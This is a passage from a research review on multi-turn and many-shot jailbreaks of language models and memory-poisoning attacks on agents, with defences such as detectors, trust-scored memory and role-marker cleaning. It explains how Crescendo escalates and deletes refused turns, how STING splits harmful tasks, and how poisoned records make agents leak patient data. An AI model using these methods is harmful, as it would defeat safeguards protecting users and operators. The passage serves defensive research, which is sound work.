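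A different mechanism might also explain the curves. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) interprets the attack as something close to temporary fine-tuning. Harmful examples shift the model's internal representation of the final request away from the region associated with refusal, and more examples shift it further. Both accounts imply a gradual internal change that begins before the first bad output, so a detector's designer doesn't have to choose between them.

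### Why bad outputs are a late warning

In the worked example, the log odds are halfway to the switch after nine shots, but 19 out of 20 answers would still be safe. A detector that flags only unsafe answers would probably raise no alert. In the office case, the first bad output may be the emailed client record itself.

The 50% point is also too high a threshold for an agent with such powers. With these constants, an operator who accepts at most a 1% chance of the record going out would have to intervene after about two shots rather than 36. Counting unsafe answers in a test sample could easily miss such a small rise.

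A detector can give earlier warning by tracking the buildup toward an unsafe answer instead of waiting for the answer itself. It can score the examples as they accumulate in the input. An operator who can read the model's output probabilities could also ask a test question in a copy of the conversation after each turn and track the log odds of the unsafe answer, which move long before the answer changes. Monitoring the model's hidden states is another way to track this buildup.

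A fixed limit on the number of examples is a poor substitute for predicting the switching point. That point varied between personas on the same model, came after a few shots on Llama-3.1-70B, and came much later for the scrambled labels. An operator would have to measure it separately for each model and each rule that matters. The operator would also have to repeat this with different kinds of earlier conversation, because a small change in the starting point can remove more than half of the expected warning.

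## Gradual escalation over several turns

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the examples in advance, including the assistant's replies. In a real conversation, the model's own replies serve as the examples, so the attacker has to begin with requests the model will comply with. Any refusals also stay in the context and push the model toward refusing again.

### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the standard example of gradual escalation. The attack opens with a harmless question about the general subject and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps, each building on something the model has just written. The user's messages need not contain anything harmful, because the model supplies the detail.

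The researchers used a mild example, a three-turn conversation about swearing, to find out which parts of the attack matter. Llama-2 70B accepted the final request 99.9% of the time after both earlier exchanges, but only 17.3% of the time when the first exchange was missing. When the final request named the swear word instead of referring back to the model's own reply, acceptance fell below 1%. (The team estimated acceptance from the probability that the reply would open with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually begins a refusal.)

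They also rebuilt the model's previous reply one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose with each added sentence and still reached 100% after they removed the most influential one. The effect came from the accumulated text, so a detector can't rely on finding one decisive sentence.

In the automated version, GPT-4 acts as the attacker and writes each question based on the target's last reply, for up to ten rounds. On 50 harmful tasks, a single run succeeded 56.2% of the time against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. A many-shot attack with 100 examples succeeded 37.0% and 35.4% of the time, respectively, though Russinovich and colleagues had to take those examples from a public dataset because the original ones came from a private model.

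When the target refuses, the tool deletes the question from the target's history and tries another wording. The target's context therefore contains only turns in which it complied. An attacker can do the same in any chat interface that lets users edit and resubmit a message. Operators can prevent this by keeping refused turns in the context.

It is less clear that the model must have written the earlier replies itself. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied five successful Crescendo conversations with Llama-3-8B and a hardened version of it. They trained small classifiers on the model's hidden states to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on ordinary single-turn examples. But when the model could see more of the earlier Crescendo conversation,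 they generally marked fewer tokens in its final, harmful reply as harmful.

The results were nearly identical when the team pasted the whole conversation into one user message, so the assistant markers made almost no difference to this model. Hiding the text of the earlier replies had a large effect in some conversations and a small one in others.

Crescendo may therefore work somewhat differently from the attacks in the previous sections, whose examples showed an assistant breaking rules. Most of the earlier replies in a Crescendo conversation are harmless, and they seem to make the last request look ordinary. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that their classifiers may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness, but the hardened model's results fit their account. That model was trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts hidden states associated with harmful output.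 The training cut the success of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average, but automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% against the original model.

### Human attackers in 2024

Human testers found the same weakness. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defences built on Llama-3-8B. Up to three testers worked on each of 240 harmful behaviours, and each tester had 30 minutes per behaviour. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences whose developers had reported single-digit success rates for automated single-turn attacks. On the three defences that the team could test both ways, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate for six automated attacks.

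Of the successful attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn. But the testers could use as many turns as they liked and any tactic, including disguising the text of a request. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of additional turns from the effects of human skill and second attempts.

Li and colleagues released 537 successful attack conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). They withheld the models' replies, so a detector tested on the set has only the prompts to work from. Developers have since used MHJ to test detectors. They can measure a detector's catch rate with it but not its false-alarm rate, because the set contains no harmless conversations.

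### Fifteen closed models in 2026

The most extensive recent comparison comes from the network company Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations. The multi-turn success rate ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Single prompts (%) | Multi-turn attacks (%) |
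|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

GPT-5.4 resisted single-prompt attacks far better than Nova 2 Lite, but Nova 2 Lite resisted multi-turn attacks better. All three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Conley and Chang don't explain why. Their single prompts, which they chose partly for high success rates, may have used disguises that worked especially well on Nova.

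The difference between the two columns in the Nova results does not isolate the effect of adding turns, because the single prompts and the conversations were different attacks. Conley and Chang describe their results as comparative, not causal. They also counted each attack separately, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks, so the rates don't show the share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded.

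Of the five strategies tested, Crescendo had the lowest success rate across all models, at 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of strategy. Within each strategy, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

Cisco tested the models without the filters that a finished product usually adds. Chang told Help Net Security that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

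### Agents that act through tools

To succeed against an agent, an attack must get it to carry out the steps of a harmful task, not just write harmful text. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker called STING to test this in *Helpful to a Fault*. A planning model divides a harmful task into phases that suit an innocent-seeming persona. A second model then works through the phases in conversation with the agent, while two judges report refusals and completed phases.

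The test covered 44 harmful behaviours in four wordings each, making 176 prompts. For each prompt, STING could try up to ten plans, each up to ten turns long. The researchers scored how much of the harmful task the agent completed, from 0 to 100. Compared with a single direct prompt, STING raised the score from 35.1 to 72.7 for Qwen3-Next, from 31.2 to 61.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 16.0 to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gains were smaller for GPT-5.1 (24.3 to 34.1) and Gemini 3 Flash (45.9 to 50.9).

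Part of the gain comes from having more tries, because the researchers kept the best score across all the plans. Allowing five plans instead of ten lowered the scores by 9.4% on average. That still left most of the gain for every model except Gemini, whose score of 47.6 was barely above the single-prompt result. The comparison doesn't show how the agents would have responded to five or ten different single prompts.

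Success against chatbots didn't carry over to agents. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, scored lower than the direct prompts on all five agents, even with access to the same tools.

Talokar and colleagues also tried simple defences on Qwen3-Next. A classifier that checked each user message reduced harmful task completion by only 3.8% in English. A moderation service that checked both the attacker's messages and the agent's replies reduced it by 12.5%. Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt reduced it by 38.9%, but also lowered the agent's performance on harmless tasks by 5.7%.

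### More turns or more tries?

A long conversation gives an attacker more chances as well as more context. Yang and colleagues hold that many turns are roughly equal to many tries, with a success rate after k tries of

S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck)

A is the ceiling that success approaches, B is how far success is below that ceiling at zero tries, and c sets how quickly the gap closes.

Luck alone can produce this curve. Suppose that an attacker can succeed at 80% of harmful tasks, and that each fresh try at one of them works 40% of the time. The overall success rate is then 32% after one try, 63% after three and almost 80% after ten. In the formula, A and B are both 0.8 and c is −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. Each try adds 60% as much as the one before, so the curve is steepest at the start. By contrast, the build-up that Bigelow and colleagues describe starts slowly and then steepens.

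However, a curve averaged over many tasks can't easily distinguish independent tries from gradual build-up. Easy tasks succeed early and hard ones late, so the average can flatten even if each conversation builds up gradually. A better measure is the hazard, the chance that the next step succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. For a single task, the hazard stays constant if the tries are independent and rises from turn to turn if they build on each other. Talokar and colleagues use hazards to analyse STING, but they compare successive plans rather than turns within a conversation.

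Extra tries raised Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4 from 56.2% per run to 98% when one success in ten runs was enough. But each run was a conversation of several turns, so this gain doesn't show whether the turns within a run mattered.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *MT-JailBench* by limiting the attackers' budgets. They first ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful behaviours, with each attack's usual settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then capped every attack at ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The table gives the success rates measured by each attack's own judge.

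| Attack | GPT-4o, usual budget (%) | GPT-4o, capped (%) | GPT-5, usual budget (%) | GPT-5, capped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 65.4 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 31.8 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 45.9 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 35.2 | 15.1 |

Crescendo's success rate barely changed, while ActorBreaker's fell by more than half, evidently because much of its success came from starting again with a different approach. Foot-In-The-Door's high scores are due in large part to a lenient judge. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, its success rate against GPT-4o under the usual budget fell from 86.8% to 17.6%.

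These results are evidence against the idea that extra turns only give the attacker more attempts, at least for Crescendo. They don't refute it, because the capped attacks could still retry and the study didn't give a single-turn attack the same number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues also compared repeated Crescendo-style conversations that differed only by chance with a method that planned a different strategy for each run. The Crescendo-style attack reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while the other method improved more gradually and ended at about the same level.

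*MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt per harmful goal and found that multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single prompts. Repeated attempts can't explain this difference, but the single prompts came from a different attack generator, which may have been weaker. *SEMA* (2026) describes an attacker that plans all its turns without seeing the target's replies. Its success rate still increases with the number of attempts, so extra attempts can help an attacker even when it learns nothing from the replies.

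*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, October 2026) measures how much of the conversation a successful attack needs. The researchers removed the earliest user messages from successful attacks and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies. They define the effective horizon as the smallest number of final user messages that recovers the original result.

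For attacks of three or more turns, the horizon averaged about 50 to 60% of the messages. In 111 successful five-turn attacks it averaged 51%, or between two and three messages. In more than half of the two-turn attacks, the last message was enough by itself.

This supports the view that the build-up is real but often shorter than the conversation. The true horizon may be somewhat longer than these figures, because each replay gives the attack another chance to succeed. The researchers looked for the shortest ending that worked, so one lucky replay could make the earlier messages seem unnecessary. They acknowledge that repeated replays would give firmer estimates, and that an attacker may have needed the discarded turns to discover the later ones.

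Earlier turns can even hinder an attack. After five unsuccessful turns, Wei, Lee and Erichson returned X-Teaming to the most promising point in the conversation and gave it up to five more turns. Average success across six models rose by 17.4 percentage points when they kept only the effective messages, and by 10.5 when they kept everything up to that point. With the shortened history, final success was 33.9% on GPT-5.6 Luna and 63.5% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

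The number of turns and the number of tries both matter, and how much each matters depends on the attack. Yang and colleagues' description fits ActorBreaker much better than Crescendo. A detector that needs a long history to raise an alarm may be too late to catch either attack.

### What each mechanism leaves for a detector

Attacks over several turns can combine conditioning by examples, splitting a task into harmless parts, and repeated attempts. Crescendo and STING both use more than one of these, so a success rate for either doesn't show which mechanism made the attack succeed. This matters to operators because each mechanism leaves evidence in a different place.

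Conditioning changes how the model responds to a request. If the office agent would refuse to send the record in a fresh conversation but sends it after the six cases, the cases have conditioned it. A stateful detector can look for evidence of this in the conversation, where the agent accepts a run of similar requests and becomes more willing to accept the next.

Splitting a task across several requests may not make the agent any more willing to break rules. Someone might ask the office agent for a client's address in one message, the account history in another and a summary for an outside partner in a third. The agent might grant each request in a fresh conversation, so a detector that tracks its readiness to break rules could find nothing unusual. The evidence is in how the results fit together. The agent's tool calls are a good place to look for it, because the task can't succeed without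 them, however innocently the requests are worded. If the user spreads the requests over several sessions, the operator also has to link those sessions.

An attacker who tries repeatedly leaves behind refusals, reworded requests and abandoned conversations. The conversation that succeeds may contain none of these, especially if the attacker can delete refused messages. An operator therefore needs records of all of an account's requests, including deleted ones. The operator can also limit how many attempts an account gets.

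Those records can make even a weak detector useful. If a detector has an independent 30% chance of catching each attack conversation, it will flag at least one of ten attempts about 97% of the time. In practice the attempts resemble each other, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the rest. False alarms accumulate in the same way. With a 2% false-alarm rate per conversation, about 18% of harmless users would trigger at least one alarm in ten conversations, so a single flag is poor grounds for blocking an account.

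## Agents that reuse past interactions as examples

In the office example, the user had to present the six cases in the same conversation as the real request. When an agent has long-term memory, its own software can add such cases to the model's context from jobs the agent did for other people weeks earlier.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle. The memory holds pairs (q₁, e₁), …, (q_N, e_N), where each q is a past task and each e is what the agent did about it. When a new task arrives, the software finds the K most similar stored tasks and places their pairs before the new task in the context. This produces an ordinary few-shot prompt, except that software chooses the examples. After the agent completes the task, the software decides whether to store the new pair.

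The agent in *EHRAgent* (2024) answers clinicians' questions by writing and running code that searches hospital databases of health records, guided by four worked examples. Xiong and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini on 2,392 questions, letting it retrieve four past cases for each. With a fixed memory of 100 correct cases, it answered 16.9% correctly. Storing every new attempt lowered that to 13.0%, while storing only the attempts that matched the known answer raised it to 38.9%.

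Even without an attack, the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely this agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not the stored output was right. Wrong answers then went back into memory and led to more wrong answers.

### Bad records from ordinary queries

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker can exploit an agent's reuse of past interactions without direct access to its memory. Their attack, MINJA, uses only queries that any user could send. The agent stores some of the resulting exchanges as bad records and retrieves them when someone else asks a similar question. In one version, a clinician who asks about one patient gets another patient's data.

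The attack depends on users sharing one memory. Developers often build agents this way because a single user rarely generates enough past cases to be useful. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent one user from directly attacking another, although someone who takes over another person's account could still attack that person's memory.

Across three agents, an average of 98.2% of the attack queries left a bad record, and 76.8% of the later test questions produced the attacker's intended result. The health-records agent produced that result for 57.0% of test questions on one hospital database, MIMIC-III, and 90.0% on another, eICU. Its average performance on unrelated hospital questions barely changed, so an operator who watched only for falling quality would not have noticed the attack.

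A stateful detector that tracks only one conversation at a time can also miss this attack, because the victim's conversation contains a single innocent question. The evidence is in the retrieved records and the attacker's earlier conversation, so the detector has to read at least one of those.

*MemoryGraft* (2025) describes a related attack in which the bad records look like past successes. Agents imitate these records on similar tasks until someone removes them. The apparent success probably works much like the "accepted" label in Vaid's experiments.

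The MINJA experiments mostly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but stored text can still mislead newer models. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 85% on GPT-5 mini and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 100 intervening harmless sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could poison all five memory systems tested. The attacks in both studies planted instructions rather than examples, so the results don't establish how readily newer models imitate a bad record.

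### A retest with correct records already stored

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of MINJA's success came from attacking agents whose memories were nearly empty. They repeated the attack on a health-records agent, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Each attack was two bad queries followed by a clean question about the targeted patient. The agent retrieved the three stored records closest to that question in edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another.

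In the first condition the memory started empty. In the second it held six correct records, four on general health questions and two on the targeted patient. The team then let the agent retrieve more records.

| Correct records at the start | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini (%) | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62 | 53 |
| Six | 3 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Six | 5 | 20 | 13.33 |
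| Six | 10 | 38 | 27.27 |

(The tests with five and ten retrieved records used four bad queries instead of two. With three retrieved records, that change had made no significant difference.)

Correct records seem to help in two ways. First, they take up some of the limited places in the context, which bad records fill by default when the memory contains nothing else. Correct records about the same patient tend to match a clean question better, because the bad records contain extra text that the question lacks. For GPT-4o-mini, adding correct records reduced the team's measure of how often bad material got through from 100% to 26.67%.

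The second way works even when bad records get through. For Llama, that measure stayed at almost 100%, yet the attack never succeeded. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues think the model followed the pattern in the correct examples, which fits Bigelow and colleagues' account of examples as evidence.

The second kind of protection is less dependable. In the tests on GPT-5.4 described earlier, four harmless examples did almost nothing to offset four harmful ones. The correct records in the hospital test may have worked better because two of them showed how to look up the patient in question correctly.

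Retrieving more records weakens both kinds of protection. If the memory holds six correct records and four bad ones, an agent that retrieves ten has all of them in its context. Most of those records would have been correct, but the attack on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded 38% of the time. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, likewise found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit.

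The retest used only one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack. Even if all 50 had failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, and that limit applies only to attacks of this kind on this question. Some of the reported percentages can't come from exactly 50 runs, so the number of runs evidently varied. In the second condition, correct records also kept accumulating in Llama's memory between attacks, which makes its 0% hard to compare with the result for GPT-4o-mini.

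Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital system with millions of records. The original study, by Dong and colleagues, gives mixed support for that. When the number of harmless queries increased from 25 to 100, attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU and from 98.9% to 97.8% on a shopping agent. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar across patients, so harmless records often match a victim's question better than malicious ones.

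An agent's protection therefore depends on how many correct records are close to the question, and even a large memory may contain none. Suppose the office agent has stored 5,000 past jobs but has never sent anything to a certain outside partner. Three bad records about that partner could fill all three example slots when a colleague first asks the agent to send the partner something. Operators could reduce this risk by adding verified examples for each sensitive action before deploying the agent.

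### Scoring records for trust

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also built two defences, the first of which scores inputs and outputs. Before the agent runs, a filter checks for suspicious phrases and can pass doubtful queries to a language model. Afterwards, a second filter checks the agent's code for dangerous operations and can use a language model to judge whether the code is relevant to the question. Each failed check subtracts a fixed penalty from a trust score, and the software stores the exchange only if the score stays above a threshold. The team reports no separate results for this defence.

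The second defence adds trust-aware retrieval. Every candidate record gets a trust score between 0 and 1, based on the earlier checks, a comparison with the known correct answer and, optionally, a second run of the code in an isolated environment. A stored record's score then decays with age. At retrieval, the software drops records below a threshold and ranks the rest by both similarity and trust. (A working hospital agent would have no answer key, so it would lose one of the strongest checks.)

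The team sent 101 attack queries to an agent with this defence, using the same model as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the memory layer, which rejected them all; none scored above 0.4. Only two of the 23 came from attack queries, probably because earlier checks had stopped most of the others. The rejections kept those two out, but they also left the memory empty, so the agent had no past interactions to learn from.

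A threshold that is too strict blocks everything, as with GPT-4o-mini, and one that is too lax lets subtle bad records in. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the layer accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were bad. All 82 had a score of exactly 1.0, so no threshold could have separated the 54 bad records from the 28 harmless ones.

The score may have been barely better than guessing at telling attacks from other records. If all 101 attack queries became candidates, the layer rejected 47 of them (47%) and 22 of the 50 other records (44%).

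Decay over time also removes the correct records that crowd out bad ones. If trust halves every 30 days and the threshold is 0.5, a correct record that started at 1.0 falls to 0.35 after 45 days and is excluded, while a bad record stored yesterday still scores 0.98. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can act shortly before the victim does, so decay has no time to take effect.

Checking queries with a language model involves a similar trade-off. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o apply a check written for this particular attack, and it caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none on the shopping agent. A general check for risk caught 123 of the 135 on MIMIC-III but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. On eICU, the general check caught 121 of 135 attack queries and flagged only three of 50 harmless ones.

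Part of the trouble is that the attacker writes the text that the score depends on. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found that false statements in a confident style received an average reliability score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh's remedy is to cap trust by source:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

When each source has a limit, confident wording cannot raise a record above it. In a simulation, 50 false statements from a low-trust source failed to overturn a fact that rested on four trusted ones, but always succeeded against simpler memories. However, the cap lowered accuracy from 100% to 54% when true corrections arrived through a low-trust source. The protection also vanished when false text passed through a trusted tool, unless the system tracked where the text originally came from.

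A cap by source is harder to apply to MINJA, because the attacker asks questions as any clinician would and the bad records come through the same channel as the good ones. A hospital could still record who created each entry. It could also withhold entries from other users until a second person has confirmed them, at least when they affect treatment.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard, a defence that compares memories for agreement, works when bad records are few but fails once consistent bad records form the majority.

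All these filters can also withhold good records. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested memory defences only on harmless conversations. A filter that judged each memory at retrieval dropped 2.2% of memories, but this affected 14.9% of questions. A blind audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled drops. Accuracy did not measurably fall. But if an agent relies on good records to crowd out bad ones, losing good records could weaken its protection against attacks, and a test without attacks cannot measure that effect.

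### The order of tool calls

Another approach looks at what the agent does instead of what the records contain. If a poisoned memory tells an agent where to send data, the agent must read the memory before it sends anything. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) tested a memory read followed by a send as a sign of an attack, using agents that read their memory through a logged tool call. This sequence appeared in all 289 successful attacks across the main tests.

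Harmless work produces the same sequence. The office agent would look up a client's details before almost any legitimate email. In Leong's tests on 13 models, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs triggered the signature. If 1% of runs were attacks, fewer than 4% of alarms would be real. A rule that also checked the recipient still flagged 45% of legitimate external emails. Leong had earlier recommended the signature as a first filter but has withdrawn that advice.

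The order of tool calls is even less useful for detecting MINJA. In an agent such as EHRAgent, the surrounding software retrieves the records, so the model never calls a memory tool and the log contains no read. Leong reproduced a MINJA-style attack on GPT-4.1 with both a memory tool and retrieval by the software. The log showed a read of the bad record before the action in all 80 successes with the memory tool, and in none of the 141 with software retrieval. The tests covered few distinct scenarios, but the lack of logged reads follows almost by definition when the software does the retrieval. A detector that monitors hidden states while the model reads tool results would not depend on this log.

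Operators can close the gap in the log by recording each automatic retrieval as a separate event, which common monitoring standards already allow. The log would then show which records were in the context when the agent acted, though not whether any of them was bad. Checks that read only the conversation can also miss harmful examples. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, July 2026), a study of coding agents, found such examples in generated files.

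A log of retrievals also helps with cleanup after an attack. Deleting the original bad record may not be enough, because the agent may already have stored new answers based on it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found that errors also survive in the rules and summaries that agents derive from their experience, which then shape new work and new summaries. They propose storing only what the agent did and how it turned out, and working out new guidance for each task. With that design, an operator who finds a bad record can use the log to trace the answers it influenced, and has no old summaries to correct.

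## Cleaning the input before the model reads it

The memory defences in the previous section control which records an agent may read. An input sanitisation layer can also alter a text before letting it through. Ackerman and Panickssery tested one of the simplest alterations, deleting role markers from anything a user sends. A fake dialogue pasted into a message then loses the labels that present half of it as the assistant's words. Other researchers have instead added example refusals or warnings to the input.

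### What a genuine marker adds

If a forged assistant turn carries the genuine marker, the model cannot distinguish it from a turn it wrote itself, which is why a harmful reply there is so persuasive. Without the marker, the same reply is only user text. For the attack to work, the model then has to infer that the passage is a dialogue, that one of the speakers represents the model, and that it should continue in that speaker's manner.

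Capable models can learn a new format for user and assistant turns from the conversation itself. Anil and colleagues replaced the user and assistant markers in 100 ordinary conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange". They compared the model's hidden states at those words with the direction that separates real user markers from real assistant markers. Over the first few exchanges, the hidden states at each substitute word became more like those at the marker it had replaced.

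A model may recognise the role of some text even without a role marker. Ye and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read hidden states, to tell which of five role markers surrounded a piece of web text. The text was the same under every marker, so the probes could learn only the marker's effect. The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. With correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% chance of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no markers and 85% with the whole conversation under a user marker. Reasoning has an unusually recognisable style, so identifying an ordinary assistant reply might depend more on its marker.

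Deleting markers removes one cue but leaves the examples in place. It helps more when the model relies heavily on that cue.

### Forcing attackers to use substitutes

Ackerman and Panickssery assumed that a perfect cleaning program existed and that the attacker knew about it, rather than building one. Their "cleaned" attacks therefore used invented markers, chosen at random for each attack from a set of plausible ones.

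This is a more demanding test than deleting the markers from a standard attack, because the attacker can adapt. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) shows how much that can matter. Its fixed-rule cleaner strips disguised characters and drops sentences that match a list of known attack phrases. It cut the success of the attack families it was designed for by 72% on one model and 82% on another, but for other families the cuts were only 27% and 26%. Those attacks were injected phrases, not fake dialogues, but any cleaner that works from a list of known patterns could have the same weakness.

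The marker experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 100 attacks from each of four datasets. Three datasets paired harmful questions with harmful answers, and the fourth consisted of insults to the user. The researchers tested the original model and a version they had fine-tuned to resist such attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged the final replies. The table gives the average share of replies they judged inappropriate after 48 examples (28 for the third harmful dataset).

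| Dataset | Original model, genuine markers (%) | Original model, substitutes (%) | Fine-tuned model, genuine markers (%) | Fine-tuned model, substitutes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful 2 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful 3 | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Substitute markers alone nearly eliminated jailbreaks on all three harmful datasets. On the first, the jailbreak rate was 1%, lower than the 6.5% the judges found when the model saw no examples. A long run of harmful questions in an unfamiliar format may have made the model more inclined to refuse.

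The insults still worked 73% of the time as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54% as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

The results for short attacks are less encouraging. With only four insulting examples, the original model insulted the user 42% of the time with genuine markers and about 45% of the time with substitutes, so cleaning gave no protection. Four examples from the harmful datasets had little effect with either kind of marker. An operator of the office agent has to worry about attacks that rely on a few examples of a weakly defended behaviour.

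Ackerman and Panickssery also measured how quickly resistance fell as examples accumulated. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood per token. The slope is the change in that logarithm each time the number of examples doubles. Extra examples make the harmful reply more likely when the slope is negative and less likely when it is positive.

| Dataset | Original model, substitutes | Fine-tuned model, genuine markers | Fine-tuned model, substitutes |
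|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful 2 | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful 3 | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

On the harmful datasets, the original model's slope was significantly flatter with substitute markers than with genuine ones. On the insults, the slope was −0.013 with either kind of marker. After fine-tuning, only the first harmful dataset still had a negative slope.

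The researchers conclude that fine-tuning and cleaning work best together. At the longest attack lengths, the combination made harmful replies less likely than either measure alone on three of the four datasets. However, the judged replies hardly differed between the combination and fine-tuning alone, because the fine-tuned model gave so few inappropriate replies with or without cleaning. Fine-tuning seems to account for most of the reduction in harmful replies, and cleaning adds little overhead.

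### The side effects of fine-tuning

The fine-tuning used about 4,000 examples, including equal numbers of attacks with genuine markers and attacks with invented ones. Every attack ended with a good reply. The researchers mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve the model's normal manner, and number puzzles to preserve its ability to learn from examples.

They then checked whether the training had made the model too cautious, using 200 harmless requests that look harmful and 200 harmful ones. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and at least as many of the harmful ones.

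To test harmless in-context learning, they showed the model up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens", without instructions. The fine-tuned model learned the task as well as the original. This is some evidence that a model can become resistant to harmful examples without losing the ability to learn from useful ones. But the test is narrow, and the number puzzles in the training data may have helped the model.

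The results for conversation quality were more mixed. On MT-Bench, a standard test of multi-turn conversation, the fine-tuned model scored 7.73 and the original 7.85, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the judges compared replies side by side on one set of harmful requests, they preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals 67 to 70% of the time and the original's 11 to 15%. In ordinary conversations, they preferred the original 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model 18 to 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. They expect more varied training conversations to reduce this drift in style.

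These checks all concern fine-tuning, and none measures how deleting markers would affect legitimate input, such as a chat log that a support worker wants summarized or code for handling role markers that a developer wants help with. Most users would probably never notice the cleaning, but an operator with many such support workers or developers among its users should test it first.

The researchers also tried to make it clearer to the model who wrote what by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states at every token, chosen according to the token's source. Without further training, the vectors either had too little effect or also disrupted the model's normal use of context. Training the model with the vectors in place worked no better than fine-tuning alone. Training the model to also predict the fake assistant's replies flattened the slopes remarkably well, but the researchers abandoned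 this method because the model might have learned the bad behaviour itself.

Fine-tuned models don't always learn roles as their trainers intend. *The Illusion of Role Separation* found that models trained to separate system text from user text often relied on the type of task or on how close a passage was to the start of the context. Adding more varied training data mostly patched one shortcut after another. Changing the position numbers assigned to each token helped the model learn clearer distinctions. Ackerman and Panickssery's model may also have learned a shortcut, such as refusing after any long series of harmful questions. That would still be useful against the attacks they tested, but it might fail against examples that look harmless individually.

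### Two disagreements with the earlier study

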